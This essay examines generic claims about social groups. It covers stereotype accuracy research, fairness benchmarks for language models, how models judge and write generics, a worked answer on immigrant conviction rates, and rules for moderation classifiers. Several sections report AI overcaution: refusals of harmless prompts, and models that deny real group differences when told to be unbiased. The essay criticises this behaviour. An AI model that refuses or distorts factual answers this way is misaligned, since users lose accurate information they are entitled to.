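Whether "men are violent" is accurate depends on what it means. Stegenga distinguishes five claims that a generic can express. The town from the first section, where 90 of 10,000 men and 10 of 10,000 women are violent offenders, shows how much these claims differ.

| Reading | What "men are violent" would mean | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Every man is violent | False |
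| Absolute | More than half of men are violent | False, since 0.9% are |
| Relative | Violence is more common among men than women | True, by a factor of nine |
| Unique capacity | Only men are violent | False |
| Capacity | At least one man is violent | True |

Stegenga describes two ways a listener can get a false belief from a correct statistic. The listener may mistake the relative claim, which is true here, for the absolute one. Or he may treat a frequency as a disposition and conclude from the crime figures that men are violent by nature.

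The social psychologist Lee Jussim has made the best-known case that many stereotypes are accurate. In the studies he relies on, researchers ask people to estimate, for instance, what share of each ethnic group has finished school, and compare the answers with census figures or other records. The estimates often follow the real differences closely. Jussim considers this one of the largest and most repeatable findings in social psychology, although he accepts that some stereotypes, such as those about national character, are much less accurate. He also argues that it is reasonable to use an accurate stereotype to judge a person when one knows nothing else about them.

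If Bian and Cimpian are right that stereotypes are mostly generic beliefs, good estimates don't show that the stereotypes are accurate. Jussim's method would score a resident of the town as fully accurate if he knew how many men are violent offenders. It would not test whether he also thought violence was part of male nature.

The philosopher Jessie Munton argues that even someone whose generalization is purely statistical and accurate can be at fault for applying it outside the conditions that make it true. Suppose that Velmian children seldom pass an algebra exam because most of their schools don't teach algebra. A tutor may know the correct pass rate, but if she expects a Velmian child from a school that does teach algebra to fail, she has misunderstood what the rate describes, and the child may lose a place in her class as a result.

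A true statistic can also lead to unfair treatment without any such misunderstanding. A landlord in the town who refuses all male tenants because men are more violent would turn away about 110 other men for every violent offender he avoided. A defender of accurate stereotypes can answer that the landlord's decision is at fault and that the figure, properly used, gives him almost no reason to refuse anyone. That seems right, and it supports publishing the figure. It gives much less support to saying "men are violent", because that statement contains no figure for the landlord to use.

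### AI models that overlook real differences

A developer that treats every difference between groups as suspect will get a model that makes factual mistakes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of Anthropic's Claude answering that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 were built on the idea that a fair model treats groups alike.

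They then wrote eight benchmarks of their own, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same.

| Benchmark | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|
| Religion | Which of two countries has a larger share of Christians |
| Occupation | Which group is overrepresented in a job |
| Law | When US law permits different treatment |
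| Asylum | Which religious group has the better claim of persecution in a country |
| Harmful assumptions | Which of two people it would be worse to make an assumption about |
| Harmful remarks | Which group a remark would harm more |
| Representation | Whether a job needs more people from one group |
| Cultural appropriation | Who should avoid a costume or custom |

The first four have factual answers, while the last four depend on values that Wang and colleagues state openly. One legal question is which item a store that bans headwear might forbid a job applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

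Each model gets two scores:

Difference awareness = *A* / *N*

Contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *U*)

*N* is the number of questions that call for a distinction, *A* is the number of those the model answers correctly, and *U* is the number of times it picks out one group when it should have treated both the same. If a model correctly answers 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction and makes 200 unwarranted distinctions on the others, it scores 0.60 and 0.75. Guessing would give about 0.33 on both. A model that always answers that the groups are the same scores 0 for difference awareness, even if it looks fair on older tests.

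Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. More capable models had better contextual awareness, meaning that a larger share of the distinctions they drew were correct. They had no better difference awareness, meaning that they were no more likely to draw a distinction when one was warranted.

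Telling three of the larger models to be unbiased usually reduced their difference awareness. Some that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither sex was. The effect was much larger on questions about values, but it also appeared on factual questions, where it has no good justification. The asylum questions were the exception, perhaps because the instruction made models less willing to deny asylum to both groups. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to make more unwarranted distinctions.

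The factual benchmarks are the better evidence of blindness to differences, because a model whose answers oppose affirmative action, for example, will lose points on the representation questions even if it has accurate information about who holds which jobs. The scores come from models that are two years old, and the benchmarks leave out medical differences and the reclaiming of slurs. The scores therefore don't show how a current model would answer a question about osteoporosis.

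Models can also fail by refusing to answer. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, including questions about absurd forms of discrimination against real groups. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright. The models of late 2026 may refuse far less, so that figure is a poor guide to them. But a low refusal rate doesn't show that a model handles group differences well. The ten models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly ever refused a question, and gave wrong answers instead.

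## How language models judge, write and answer generics

When a user asks whether immigrants commit crimes, a language model has to decide what the question means before it can answer. It then has to word its own claims about immigrants, which may also be generics. Researchers have mostly studied these tasks separately, and much of the evidence comes from sentences about animals, objects and medicine.

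### Which generics models accept

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* tested twelve models on the 84 generics that Ryu and colleagues had given to people and on 732 from a collection of naturally occurring generics. Each model rated how acceptable every sentence was, from −3 to +3, and answered the same questions about prevalence and cue validity as the people had.

The models were generally more accepting of sentences that say a kind has a feature when the feature was more prevalent or more distinctive. Prevalence tended to matter less when the feature was distinctive, as it does for people. The researchers estimated this effect 48 times, using different models and data. Its direction matched the one found in people 43 times, but it was statistically significant only 14 times, so the resemblance is fairly loose. Prevalence and distinctiveness explained only 3% to 42% of the variation in a model's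 ratings of Ryu and colleagues' sentences, compared with 55% for people's ratings.

The researchers then added two more factors from the psychology of generics. One was whether a property is characteristic of the kind, as laying eggs is of ducks. Almost every model accepted generics more readily when the property was characteristic. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", for example, and nearly all the models rated right-handedness as uncharacteristic of Canadians.

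The other factor, whether the property is striking, made almost no difference. The models identified carrying malaria as alarming, but that didn't make them more likely to accept a generic. If the same is true of sentences about people, a model won't accept "immigrants commit crimes" more easily just because crime is frightening. But the study tested striking properties of things like mosquitoes, knives and car crashes, and the researchers warn that their results may not carry over to social groups.

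To look for other influences, the researchers had six small models explain their reasoning before giving a rating. Explanations that ended in rejection were more likely to contain words such as "all", "generalization" and "misleading", while those that ended in acceptance were more likely to contain "correct" and "fact". So the researchers also had every model rate whether each sentence was factually accurate and whether it claimed more than the facts support. Accuracy was the strongest predictor of acceptance in almost every model. Together, the six factors explained 42% to 85% of the variation in each model's ratings of Ryu and colleagues' feature sentences.

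This is less informative than it sounds, because asking whether "ducks lay eggs" is accurate is almost the same as asking whether it is acceptable, and philosophers disagree about what makes a generic accurate. The two questions aren't identical, since the models rejected up to a quarter of the statements they had rated accurate. But the accuracy ratings themselves rose with prevalence and with how characteristic the property was. On the naturally occurring feature sentences, all six factors together explained the least variation for the two newest of the twelve models, only 10% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 20% for Qwen3.8-Flash.

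An experiment on the internal computations of the six small models gives better evidence that accuracy affects acceptance. As a model processes a sentence, it computes lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers found the direction in which these numbers shift when a model rates a sentence as more accurate. They moved the hidden states of low-rated sentences to the positions of high-rated ones along that direction, and vice versa. In five of the six models, acceptability ratings moved the same way as accuracy, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The same swap for strikingness changed them by at most 0.07 points.

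### Why models reject "engineers are male"

People reject "engineers are male" more firmly than Ryu and colleagues' formula predicts, and the models reject it even more firmly. The models agree that most engineers are male but rate the generic as inaccurate and as claiming too much. On average, each of the twelve models also judged the other generics about people more harshly than the formula predicts. Their rejection of "engineers are male" might be a sound reading of the sentence, or developers might have trained them to reject anything that resembles a stereotype.

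The best evidence that the models read generics soundly comes from sentences about animals. Almost every model also rejected "ducks are female" and "lions are male" and rated both as inaccurate, while people were nearly neutral about them. Developers probably didn't train the models to avoid stereotypes about ducks or lions. Leslie's theory also counts these sentences as false, because the exceptions have a rival property, such as being male in the case of ducks. Women who are engineers are exceptions of the same sort. The models may apply this standard more strictly than people do.

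Some evidence suggests that training influences models' answers, but it concerns a different kind of sentence. Five of the six small models rejected "knives cut people", although all six rated it as accurate. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made small models reluctant to endorse unqualified statements about harm. This explanation is incomplete, because the small models accepted "car crashes kill people". The researchers also don't apply it to the sentence about engineers.

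The models could also have learned this reluctance from their training text, in which people often object to generalizations about men and women. The human participants in Ryu and colleagues' study rejected the sentence about engineers too, so this reluctance can arise without safety training.

Comparing the models with their earlier versions, from before their developers trained them to follow instructions and avoid harm, would help decide between these explanations. If the earlier version of a model rejects "ducks are female" but accepts "engineers are male", later training is probably responsible. If it rejects both, the cause is more likely to be the text it learned from or the way it reads generics.

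Calling the sentence inaccurate is defensible as a judgment of the generic, but a user who wants to know about the profession may wrongly conclude that men are not a majority of engineers. Some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested made a similar factual mistake when told to be unbiased. A model can prevent the misunderstanding by giving the share of engineers who are men.

### Generics in scientific summaries

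Models that are strict about other people's generics may still write their own. *Generics in science communication* cites a 2025 study by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, who found that models summarizing scientific texts often replaced qualified claims with generics. Suppose a paper reports that 60 autistic teenagers in one city spent more time on screens than their classmates. If a model summarizes this as "autistic people spend more time on screens", it leaves out the age, location and size of the sample.

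Peters, Chin-Yee and three other researchers then tested whether models also rate such claims differently from people. They took 18 conclusions from recent psychology and medical papers and wrote each in three ways: as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". One conclusion was that autistic people have longer daily screen use and a higher risk of screen addiction. The participants were 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with higher degrees. The researchers also collected 50 sets of answers from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

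Everyone used five-point scales to rate how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The table shows how much four of the groups differed from laypeople in their ratings of generics.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
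| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The models' ratings differed from the experts' more than laypeople's did, especially on credibility. But the credibility gap has little to do with generics, because the models also rated the past-tense and hedged versions as more credible than the experts did. Some of the conclusions, such as that statins reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes, are well established, so a high rating may just reflect knowledge of the research.

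The ratings of how widely a conclusion applies are more relevant. Putting a generic into the past tense lowered the models' ratings less than laypeople's, with a difference of 0.20 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.28 for DeepSeek. This might help explain the summaries, since a model that treats "the treatment helped patients" and "the treatment helps patients" as nearly equal in scope may be less likely to keep the narrower past-tense version.

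The models differed more when they had to choose a wording. Participants in *Generics in science communication* also chose the best way to report a treatment with a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests that" and only 6% chose the plain generic. DeepSeek also usually preferred "suggests", but ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time. One reason it gave was that the generic is "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". In this study, though, laypeople took generics to apply more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so a generic that laypeople find easy may also mislead them.

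These results come from two models that are more than a year old, and 50 answers from one model are less informative than answers from 50 different people. The question about wording also involved only one imaginary treatment. It shows a tendency in ChatGPT-5, but not how often a current model's summaries overgeneralize.

### Generics in answers about cultures

In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) looked for generalizations in language models' answers to ordinary users' questions. They collected 376,350 posts from 57 Reddit forums associated with India, China, the Philippines, the United States, Korea, Russia and Turkey. Three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B, answered every post. A larger Llama model then judged whether each of the more than one million answers contained a generalization about a cultural group.

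The judge's instructions come close to defining a group generic. They describe a typical generalization as a social group followed by a property, without a quantifier. The judge must ignore statistics and claims limited by words such as "some" or "many", but count exaggerations with "always" or "never". One generalizing sentence is enough for the whole answer to count as generalizing, even if it follows a disclaimer.

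No model generalized in more than 15% of its answers. Ministral generalized most often, followed by Gemma and then Llama. Pawar and colleagues also compared the models on the three most common topics for each country, and this order held in 19 of the 21 comparisons. One exception was food in Korea, where Llama generalized about as often as Ministral and more often than Gemma.

Many of the posts gave a model little reason to mention a group, which may be partly why the rate was only 15%. Over half the posts came from Indian forums, some of which are about tax, skin care or credit cards. The rate could be much higher for questions that ask what a group is like. The researchers didn't measure how often Reddit users generalized in their own replies, so there is no human rate to compare with the models'.

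The judge's labels are also uncertain, and Pawar and colleagues treat them as noisy estimates. Two people checked 150 of the judge's decisions, but only on Llama's answers, so the check can't confirm the ranking. The judge also belongs to the same model family as Llama, which could have helped Llama get the lowest rate.

Pawar and colleagues found that generalizing was mostly unrelated to the other qualities they measured, such as whether an answer was clear and relevant, or sounded as if a member of the group had written it. So a developer who trains a model to write more clearly, or more like a member of the group, shouldn't expect it to generalize about groups less often as a result.

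### What the specifications leave open

The ban on hateful content in OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec doesn't prevent a model from answering a question about immigrants and crime. OpenAI also asks the model to apply the same standards in similar cases and to give more weight to views backed by reliable evidence. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution calls for balanced information on contested questions and plain statements where the evidence is clear. Neither document has a specific rule for generalizations that leave out how many members of a group they cover.

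The evidence on "immigrants commit crimes" is clear on some readings and not on others, so a model must work out which reading the user has in mind before it can decide whether the question is settled or contested.

OpenAI's August 2026 clarification about false or unsupported premises has the same limitation. If a user asks why immigrants commit crimes, the premise is true if it means only that some immigrants do, but it may be false on a stronger reading. A model that corrects the premise without saying which reading it rejects could seem to deny something obvious.

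The instruction to apply the same standards is more useful. A model that answers "Are men violent?" with crime figures and "Are immigrants criminals?" with a warning about stereotypes treats similar questions differently. A developer can check for this by changing only the group in a question and comparing the answers. The model should give rates, make comparisons and state its uncertainty as readily for one group as for another, though the answers should differ because the facts about the groups do.

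### Replies that take account of scope

In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026) studied counterspeech, the practice of challenging hateful messages with replies instead of removing them. They labeled the scope of each stereotype in 496 English, Spanish and Italian messages as universal, majority or essentialist. The three types of claim seem to call for different replies, as these invented examples show.

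| Scope | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | "All Velmians steal" | One honest Velmian |
| Majority | "Most Velmians steal" | The share of Velmians who steal |
| Essentialist | "Velmians are born thieves" | Evidence that theft depends on circumstances |

Damo and colleagues put generic claims in the majority category, together with statistical ones. About 71% of the English messages that contained a stereotype received this label. Grouping the two kinds of claim is convenient, and their three English-speaking annotators agreed closely on scope. But a figure that refutes "most Velmians steal" may not refute "Velmians steal", since the speaker can say they meant something weaker.

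The researchers compared four prompts. The first contained only the hateful message, and the second added a short statement of the stereotype behind it. The third replaced that statement with labels for scope, the kind of trait (such as criminality or low intelligence), and whether the stereotype was explicit. The fourth included both the statement and the labels. None of the prompts told the model how to answer a universal claim differently from an essentialist one.

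Native speakers of each language rated a small Ministral model's replies to 25 messages. In English, the average rating out of 5 was 3.89 with the message alone, 3.64 with the stereotype stated but no labels, 4.53 with the labels and 4.63 with everything. Across the three languages, the raters' favorite reply came from one of the two prompts with labels in 204 of 225 comparisons.

It is unclear how much scope contributed to this, because the researchers always added it together with the other labels. One sample reply does use scope, describing an insult to any woman who wants an abortion as a "universal" claim that ignores women's differing reasons. The published English replies also tend to be much longer when the prompt includes labels, and raters may have preferred them partly for their length.

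The raters estimated how likely a reply was to reduce hateful attitudes. The researchers didn't show the replies to people who held those attitudes or measure what they believed afterwards, so the ratings don't show that the replies would change anyone's mind.

Another problem is that the factuality score rewards a reply for the number of specific facts it contains. One English reply claimed that studies show over 90% of American abortions involve women with no criminal history. It named no study, yet the language models used as judges gave it an average of 4.33 out of 5 for factuality. A model trained on such scores could learn to invent statistics. This would be especially harmful in replies to generics, because a reader who finds that the figure in a correction is false may decide that the original claim was true.

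### A worked answer

Suppose a user in an invented country asks a chatbot whether immigrants commit crimes. The latest official figures for adults are as follows.

| | Immigrants | People born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 35, as a share of the group | 30% | 15% |
| Men under 35 with a conviction last year | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Everyone else with a conviction last year | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Whole group with a conviction last year | 1.26% | 0.94% |

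The overall rate is higher for immigrants, although immigrants have the lower rate both among young men and among everyone else. This happens because young men have far more convictions than other people and make up twice as large a share of the immigrants. If immigrants had the same mix of ages and sexes as people born in the country, their overall rate would be

0.15 × 3.5% + 0.85 × 0.3% = 0.78%

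which is below the 0.94% for people born there.

A model might refuse by saying "I can't make generalizations about immigrants." This avoids repeating the stereotype, but the user learns nothing and may suspect that the model is hiding unwelcome figures. The user also hasn't asked for hateful content. Refusing would make more sense if the user wanted a leaflet calling immigrants criminals, and even then the model could offer to write an accurate one.

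A denial such as "No, immigrants don't commit crimes" is false because it sounds like a claim that none do. "No, that's a harmful stereotype" avoids the falsehood but doesn't tell the user what is wrong with the sentence. "No, immigrants commit fewer crimes than other people" is the most tempting because it matches the adjusted rate, but a user who looks up the official table will find 1.26% against 0.94% and may conclude that the model lied.

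A better answer would give the rates and explain the comparison:

> Some do, but nearly 99 in 100 adult immigrants here had no conviction last year. Their overall conviction rate was higher than that of people born here (1.26% compared with 0.94%), mainly because young men, who have more convictions in both groups, make up twice as large a share of immigrants as of people born here. Among men under 35, 3.5% of immigrants had a conviction, compared with 4.0% of those born here. Immigrants also had a lower rate among all other adults. Convictions leave out crimes that the police never solve, so these figures can't show exactly who commits crimes.

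The answer starts with prevalence because people tend to take a generic to cover nearly the whole group. It then gives the figure that seems to support the user's sentence before explaining it, so that someone who already knows the figure has no reason to think the model left it out. The model never has to call the generic true or false. The answer also gives a cause other than the immigrants' origins, so the user has less reason to look for one in the immigrants' nature.

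Someone who wants less immigration could object that the adjustment explains away a real problem, because victims of crime don't care about the offender's age. The objection is reasonable, since the overall rate matters to a government planning for courts and prisons. The adjusted rate bears on whether being an immigrant makes a person more likely to offend. The model should give both rates and let the user decide what they imply for policy.

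The answer also moves some of the suspicion onto young men, another group that people stereotype. It avoids the generic "young men commit crimes", but a reader may form that belief anyway. The rates of 3.5% and 4.0% help, because they show that at least 96 in 100 young men in each group had no conviction. Leaving young men out would avoid this suspicion, but it would also remove the explanation for the immigrants' higher overall rate.

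In another country, immigrants might have the higher rate even after adjustment. The model should then report that just as plainly, along with other likely causes supported by evidence, such as unemployment or differences in policing. A model that looks for an explanation only when the figures are unfavorable to immigrants applies a double standard.

This depends on having real figures. A model that doesn't know which country the user means can ask, or give figures for one country and name it. If it can't find reliable data, it can still explain that "some immigrants", "most immigrants" and "more than other people" are different claims, and that checking the last one requires conviction rates for people of similar age and sex. Inventing percentages would make the answer look more complete, and most users couldn't easily tell that the figures were made up.

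## Rules that classifiers and specifications could use

The worked answer about immigrants and convictions used about a hundred words to address a three-word generic. A chatbot can answer at that length, but a platform that judges millions of posts by its users needs a rule that a program can apply quickly. The table lists five candidate rules.

| Rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Form | Flag a sentence that ascribes a property to a protected group with no word or figure for how many members have it. |
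| Trait | Flag a sentence that ascribes criminality, violence, dishonesty, disease or low intelligence to a protected group, or to "some", "many" or "most" of its members. |
| Score | Add up points for several features of the wording, and flag a sentence that scores above 0.62. |
| Checklist | Flag a text if it targets a protected group, is derogatory and seems sincere, and if it also contains a slur, a negative stereotype, dehumanization, scapegoating, a call for exclusion, a threat or incitement. |
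| Context | Flag nothing. An AI assistant that makes or discusses the statement adds a quantity, cause or comparison if readers would otherwise draw a false conclusion. |

Immigrants count as a protected group here, although some policies leave them out. The form rule needs only a program that recognizes generics, while the trait rule needs a list of traits, and someone has to defend every item on it. This list omits laziness, for example, though an employer who thinks Velmians are lazy may not hire them. It includes disease, so the rule would flag the useful statement that Velmians carry the gene for a blood disorder.

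### Scoring the wording

The score rule adapts a method from *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025). The paper's score measures how strongly a sentence's wording suggests a stereotype, and by design it does not account for whether the claim is insulting.

A language model first finds the words that name the group. It classifies them as negative, neutral or positive, as a noun ("Asians") or another form ("he is Asian"), and as covering the whole group, a subset or one person. It then analyzes the claim. A lasting characteristic scores higher than a single act, and an abstract description ("she is aggressive") higher than a concrete one ("she kicks him"). An explanation lowers the score, because people tend to explain surprising behavior more than behavior they expect.

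To decide how much each answer should count, the researchers used ratings from an earlier study in which people had compared stereotypes four at a time. They fitted a linear formula to those ratings:

score = β₀ + β₁A₁ + … + βₙAₙ

Each *A* is 1 if the sentence has a particular feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the βs are the weights that best reproduce people's ratings. The share of the group that the sentence covers had the strongest influence. A sentence that names no group scores 0.

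The table applies the scheme to three of the test sentences, using the scores that the researchers published for other sentences with matching features. Their prompt covered only race and gender, so the score for immigrants assumes a wider list of categories.

| Feature | "Men are violent" | "Some immigrants are criminals" | "Black Americans face discrimination in housing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words for the group | Neutral noun | Neutral noun | Neutral noun |
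| Coverage | Whole group | Subset | Whole group |
| Claim | Lasting trait | Lasting trait | Something done to the group |
| Description | Abstract | Abstract | Not applicable |
| Explanation | None | None | Not applicable |
| Score | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The most useful part of the method, shown in the last column, is that the model has to separate what a group is like from what happens to it, which the form rule can't do. The sentence about housing therefore scores lower than the one about men, although both are generics.

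But because the score ignores content, a platform that used it alone would treat some ordinary remarks like insults. "Men get hungry when they work hard" and "Women don't know how to drive" both score 0.63, while the human ratings were 0.49 and 0.68 on the same scale.

Two annotators who applied the scheme by hand to 100 stereotypes about race or gender agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Llama-3.3-70B matched the annotators' answers 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4 matched them 83% of the time. Both models did much worse at recognizing that a sentence was about a subset of a group, which is important for quantified statements. Llama's F1 was 0.31 and GPT-4's was 0.46. They were also unreliable at recognizing that a claim was about neither behavior nor a characteristic, with F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.60, and the classification of the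 sentence about housing depends on that answer.

Görge and colleagues used only stereotypes, so their results don't show how many ordinary sentences would score as high. They also don't propose a threshold. The score rule's threshold of 0.62 falls between the scores for the whole group and for a subset, which are less than 0.03 apart. On 483 further stereotypes, the automatic scores differed from people's ratings by 0.07 on average, so the threshold depends on a difference much smaller than the method's typical error.

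### Ten questions

The checklist rule comes from Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*. They drew on legal definitions and platform policies to break the judgment into ten yes-or-no questions, shortened here:

1. Does the text target anyone because of a protected characteristic?
2. Is it derogatory or insulting about them for that reason?
3. Does it use slurs, epithets or negative stereotypes?
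4. Does it dehumanize a group or portray it as a monstrous threat?
5. Does it blame a group for society's problems, or accuse it of wrongdoing, just because of who its members are?
6. Does it call for excluding the group or denying it equal rights?
7. Does it threaten the group or wish it harm?
8. Does it urge others to attack the group?
9. Does the author seem to mean it, and not just quote, report or joke?
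10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked because of their identity?

A language model answers each question without seeing its other answers, so a slur that settles one question is less likely to affect the others. The answers then go into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no branches that ends in a verdict. The researchers trained the tree on a dataset's labeled examples, so it learned which combinations of answers the annotators had treated as hateful.

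The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On the HateXplain dataset, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 0.63 when asked directly whether a text was hate speech and 0.80 with the checklist. On HateCheck, its score rose from 0.88 to 0.96. Part of the gain may come from the examples that accompanied each checklist question and from the labeled data behind the tree, since the direct question had neither.

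Training a model on labeled posts worked about as well as using the checklist. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, the trained model averaged 0.89 on unfamiliar datasets and the checklist 0.87 when both had learned from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. When both had learned from HateXplain, the trained model averaged 0.86 and the checklist 0.88. The checklist's clearer advantage is that a reviewer can see which answers led to a verdict and challenge one of them.

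Generics expose a problem with the question about slurs, which also asks about negative stereotypes and is the first branch in one published decision tree. The researchers gave the model sample answers, including some for a claim that an immigrant group tends to commit more crimes. In the sample answer to this question, they note that the claim contains no explicit slur and is just negative. A model that follows the example may answer "no" for a negative stereotype, even though the question asks about them.

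Elsewhere, the sample answers treat the claim as scapegoating that would make members of the group feel labeled as criminals. But the questions about derogatory language and how members would feel had little influence on the trees. The most influential questions were about dehumanization, threats, slurs or stereotypes, sincerity and incitement. Girón and colleagues suggest that the milder questions are redundant, because a text that dehumanizes a group is almost always derogatory too. This is plausible for their posts, but a calmly worded generic can be derogatory without having any of the severe features. A tree trained on posts like theirs will therefore probably pass many damaging generics.

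The checklist rule avoids this by using a fixed combination of answers. Girón and colleagues chose not to use one because datasets define hate differently, and their results don't show how well the rule's combination would work.

Asking ten questions also takes time. The Mistral model needed about 1.2 seconds per text on a single graphics card, so a million posts would take about 14 days. A platform could shorten this by using more cards or running a faster filter first.

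### Exempting hedged claims

Writers often limit a claim about a group with "on average" or "in this sample", and a rule could exempt such claims. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) does this in its benchmark of news passages that exploit readers' mental shortcuts. Stereotyping is one of the benchmark's nine categories, and the annotators' codebook lists "Immigrants tend to..." as a sign of it but exempts "properly hedged" statistical claims.

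The distinction between "tend to" and "on average" is a fine one, because both are hedges and allow for exceptions equally clearly. "On average" suggests that someone has measured something, but a writer can add it without having measured anything. "On average, immigrants commit more crimes" also leaves out the group immigrants are being compared with.

Two trained annotators applied the codebook to 50 English news articles. Their kappa for whether an article contained any stereotyping was 0.53. If each had found stereotyping in 14 articles, the number in the final version, they would have agreed on about 40 of the 50, compared with 30 by chance.

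Fettach and De Bie also tested six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, but gave them a one-line definition of stereotyping that didn't mention the exemption, so the test doesn't show whether models can apply it. The results for appeals to authority are a reason for doubt. The annotators marked this category only if someone's credentials took the place of evidence. Among the passages that the models marked as appeals to authority but no annotator had marked for any category, 59% contained a term such as "expert" or "study", compared with 26% of random passages of the same length. A model that flags manipulation because of the word "study" may exempt claims for equally superficial reasons.

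### Classifiers that read the rule

A developer could try all four flagging rules on gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that classifies text according to a written policy. The score rule would need a separate program to do the arithmetic, but the others are short enough to paste into the policy unchanged.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model classified 46.3% of items correctly in an internal test, and the smaller one 43.6%. These figures are low partly because an item counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under several policies at once. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model with 86% accuracy on each policy would get all five right for only 47% of items. On a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, both models had an F1 of 0.83.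 Neither test measures performance on generic statements separately.

The model may also fail to follow an unusual clause in a policy. OpenAI developed the approach by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgments. If those experts usually allowed polite stereotypes, the model may tend to allow them too, even when a new policy prohibits them. Its written reasoning may not reveal this, since OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy.

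A clause that depends on facts, such as one allowing "accurate statistics about a group", would be riskier still. On a test of short factual questions without web access, the larger version answered 14% correctly and 82% incorrectly. It could check whether a post names a source, but a developer shouldn't rely on its memory to judge whether the figure is right.

### The seven sentences under five rules

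The table shows how a careful reader would apply each rule to the sentences if they appeared without surrounding text. For the context rule, it shows what an assistant might add.

| Sentence | Form | Trait | Score | Checklist | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Women are nurturing" | Flag | Pass | Flag | Pass | People vary, and upbringing may play a part |
| "Men are violent" | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | The share of men who are violent, compared with women |
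| "Most violent offenders are men" | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Pass | The share of men who are offenders |
| "Immigrants commit crimes" | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Rates for immigrants and others, overall and by age and sex |
| "Some immigrants are criminals" | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass | How many, and how that compares |
| "Black Americans face discrimination in housing" | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass | What tests with matched applicants have found |
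| "Autistic people avoid eye contact" | Flag | Pass | Flag | Pass | Many do not, and some who do find it tiring |

The form rule flags all five generics, including the report of discrimination, which is reason enough not to use it for blocking. The score rule does only slightly better. It doesn't flag the sentence about housing, but it still flags a compliment and a possibly helpful remark about autism because, like the form rule, it ignores the trait the sentence ascribes.

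The trait rule treats "Some immigrants are criminals" differently from the other rules. It covers statements about "some" members of a group, so speakers can't avoid it by adding that word, but it also flags this sentence, which is plainly true. The checklist rule allows the sentence because it doesn't accuse people just for being immigrants. A model might still flag it under a news report about a new shelter, where it would suggest more than it states.

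The score for "most violent offenders are men" is unclear because it depends on which words the model identifies as the group. If it identified "men" instead of "violent offenders" as the group and treated violent offending as their trait, the sentence would score about 0.63, the same as "men are violent". A program that applies the trait rule could make a similar mistake.

All four flagging rules apply to "men are violent" and "immigrants commit crimes", but their agreement doesn't show that every post saying such things should be flagged. A woman who writes "men are violent" after years of abuse means it sincerely, so the checklist's question about sincerity won't keep her post from being flagged. Any of the four rules could also flag the Swedish post about violence against women unless the program considered the post's helpline and purpose.

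### A million posts

The table gives each sentence equal weight, but a platform has to consider how often each kind occurs. Of the tweets about ethnic and gender groups that Peters and Ojea Quintana examined, 24.5% had generics. A million posts that mention an ethnic or gender group would therefore include about 245,000 that their classifier marks as containing a generic. (Most posts on a platform mention no such group, so this is not a million posts of every kind.)

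The share of those generics that are harmful enough to block is unknown, so the calculation assumes 5%, or 12,250 posts, and treats every other post as acceptable. It also assumes that the generics classifier's precision and recall are both 0.72, which fits its reported F1, although other pairs of values would too.

Under the form rule, the platform blocks all 245,000 posts that the classifier marks:

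harmful posts blocked = 0.72 × 12,250 = 8,820

acceptable posts blocked = 245,000 − 8,820 = 236,180

For the trait rule, assume that a program catches 80% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones.

harmful posts blocked = 0.80 × 12,250 = 9,800

acceptable posts blocked = 0.02 × 987,750 = 19,755

The form rule blocks about 27 acceptable posts for every harmful one, and the trait rule blocks about two. The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions about how many generics are harmful.

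| Share of generics assumed harmful | Form: harmful blocked | Form: acceptable blocked | Trait: harmful blocked | Trait: acceptable blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,764 | 243,236 | 1,960 | 19,951 |
| 5% | 8,820 | 236,180 | 9,800 | 19,755 |
| 20% | 35,280 | 209,720 | 39,200 | 19,020 |

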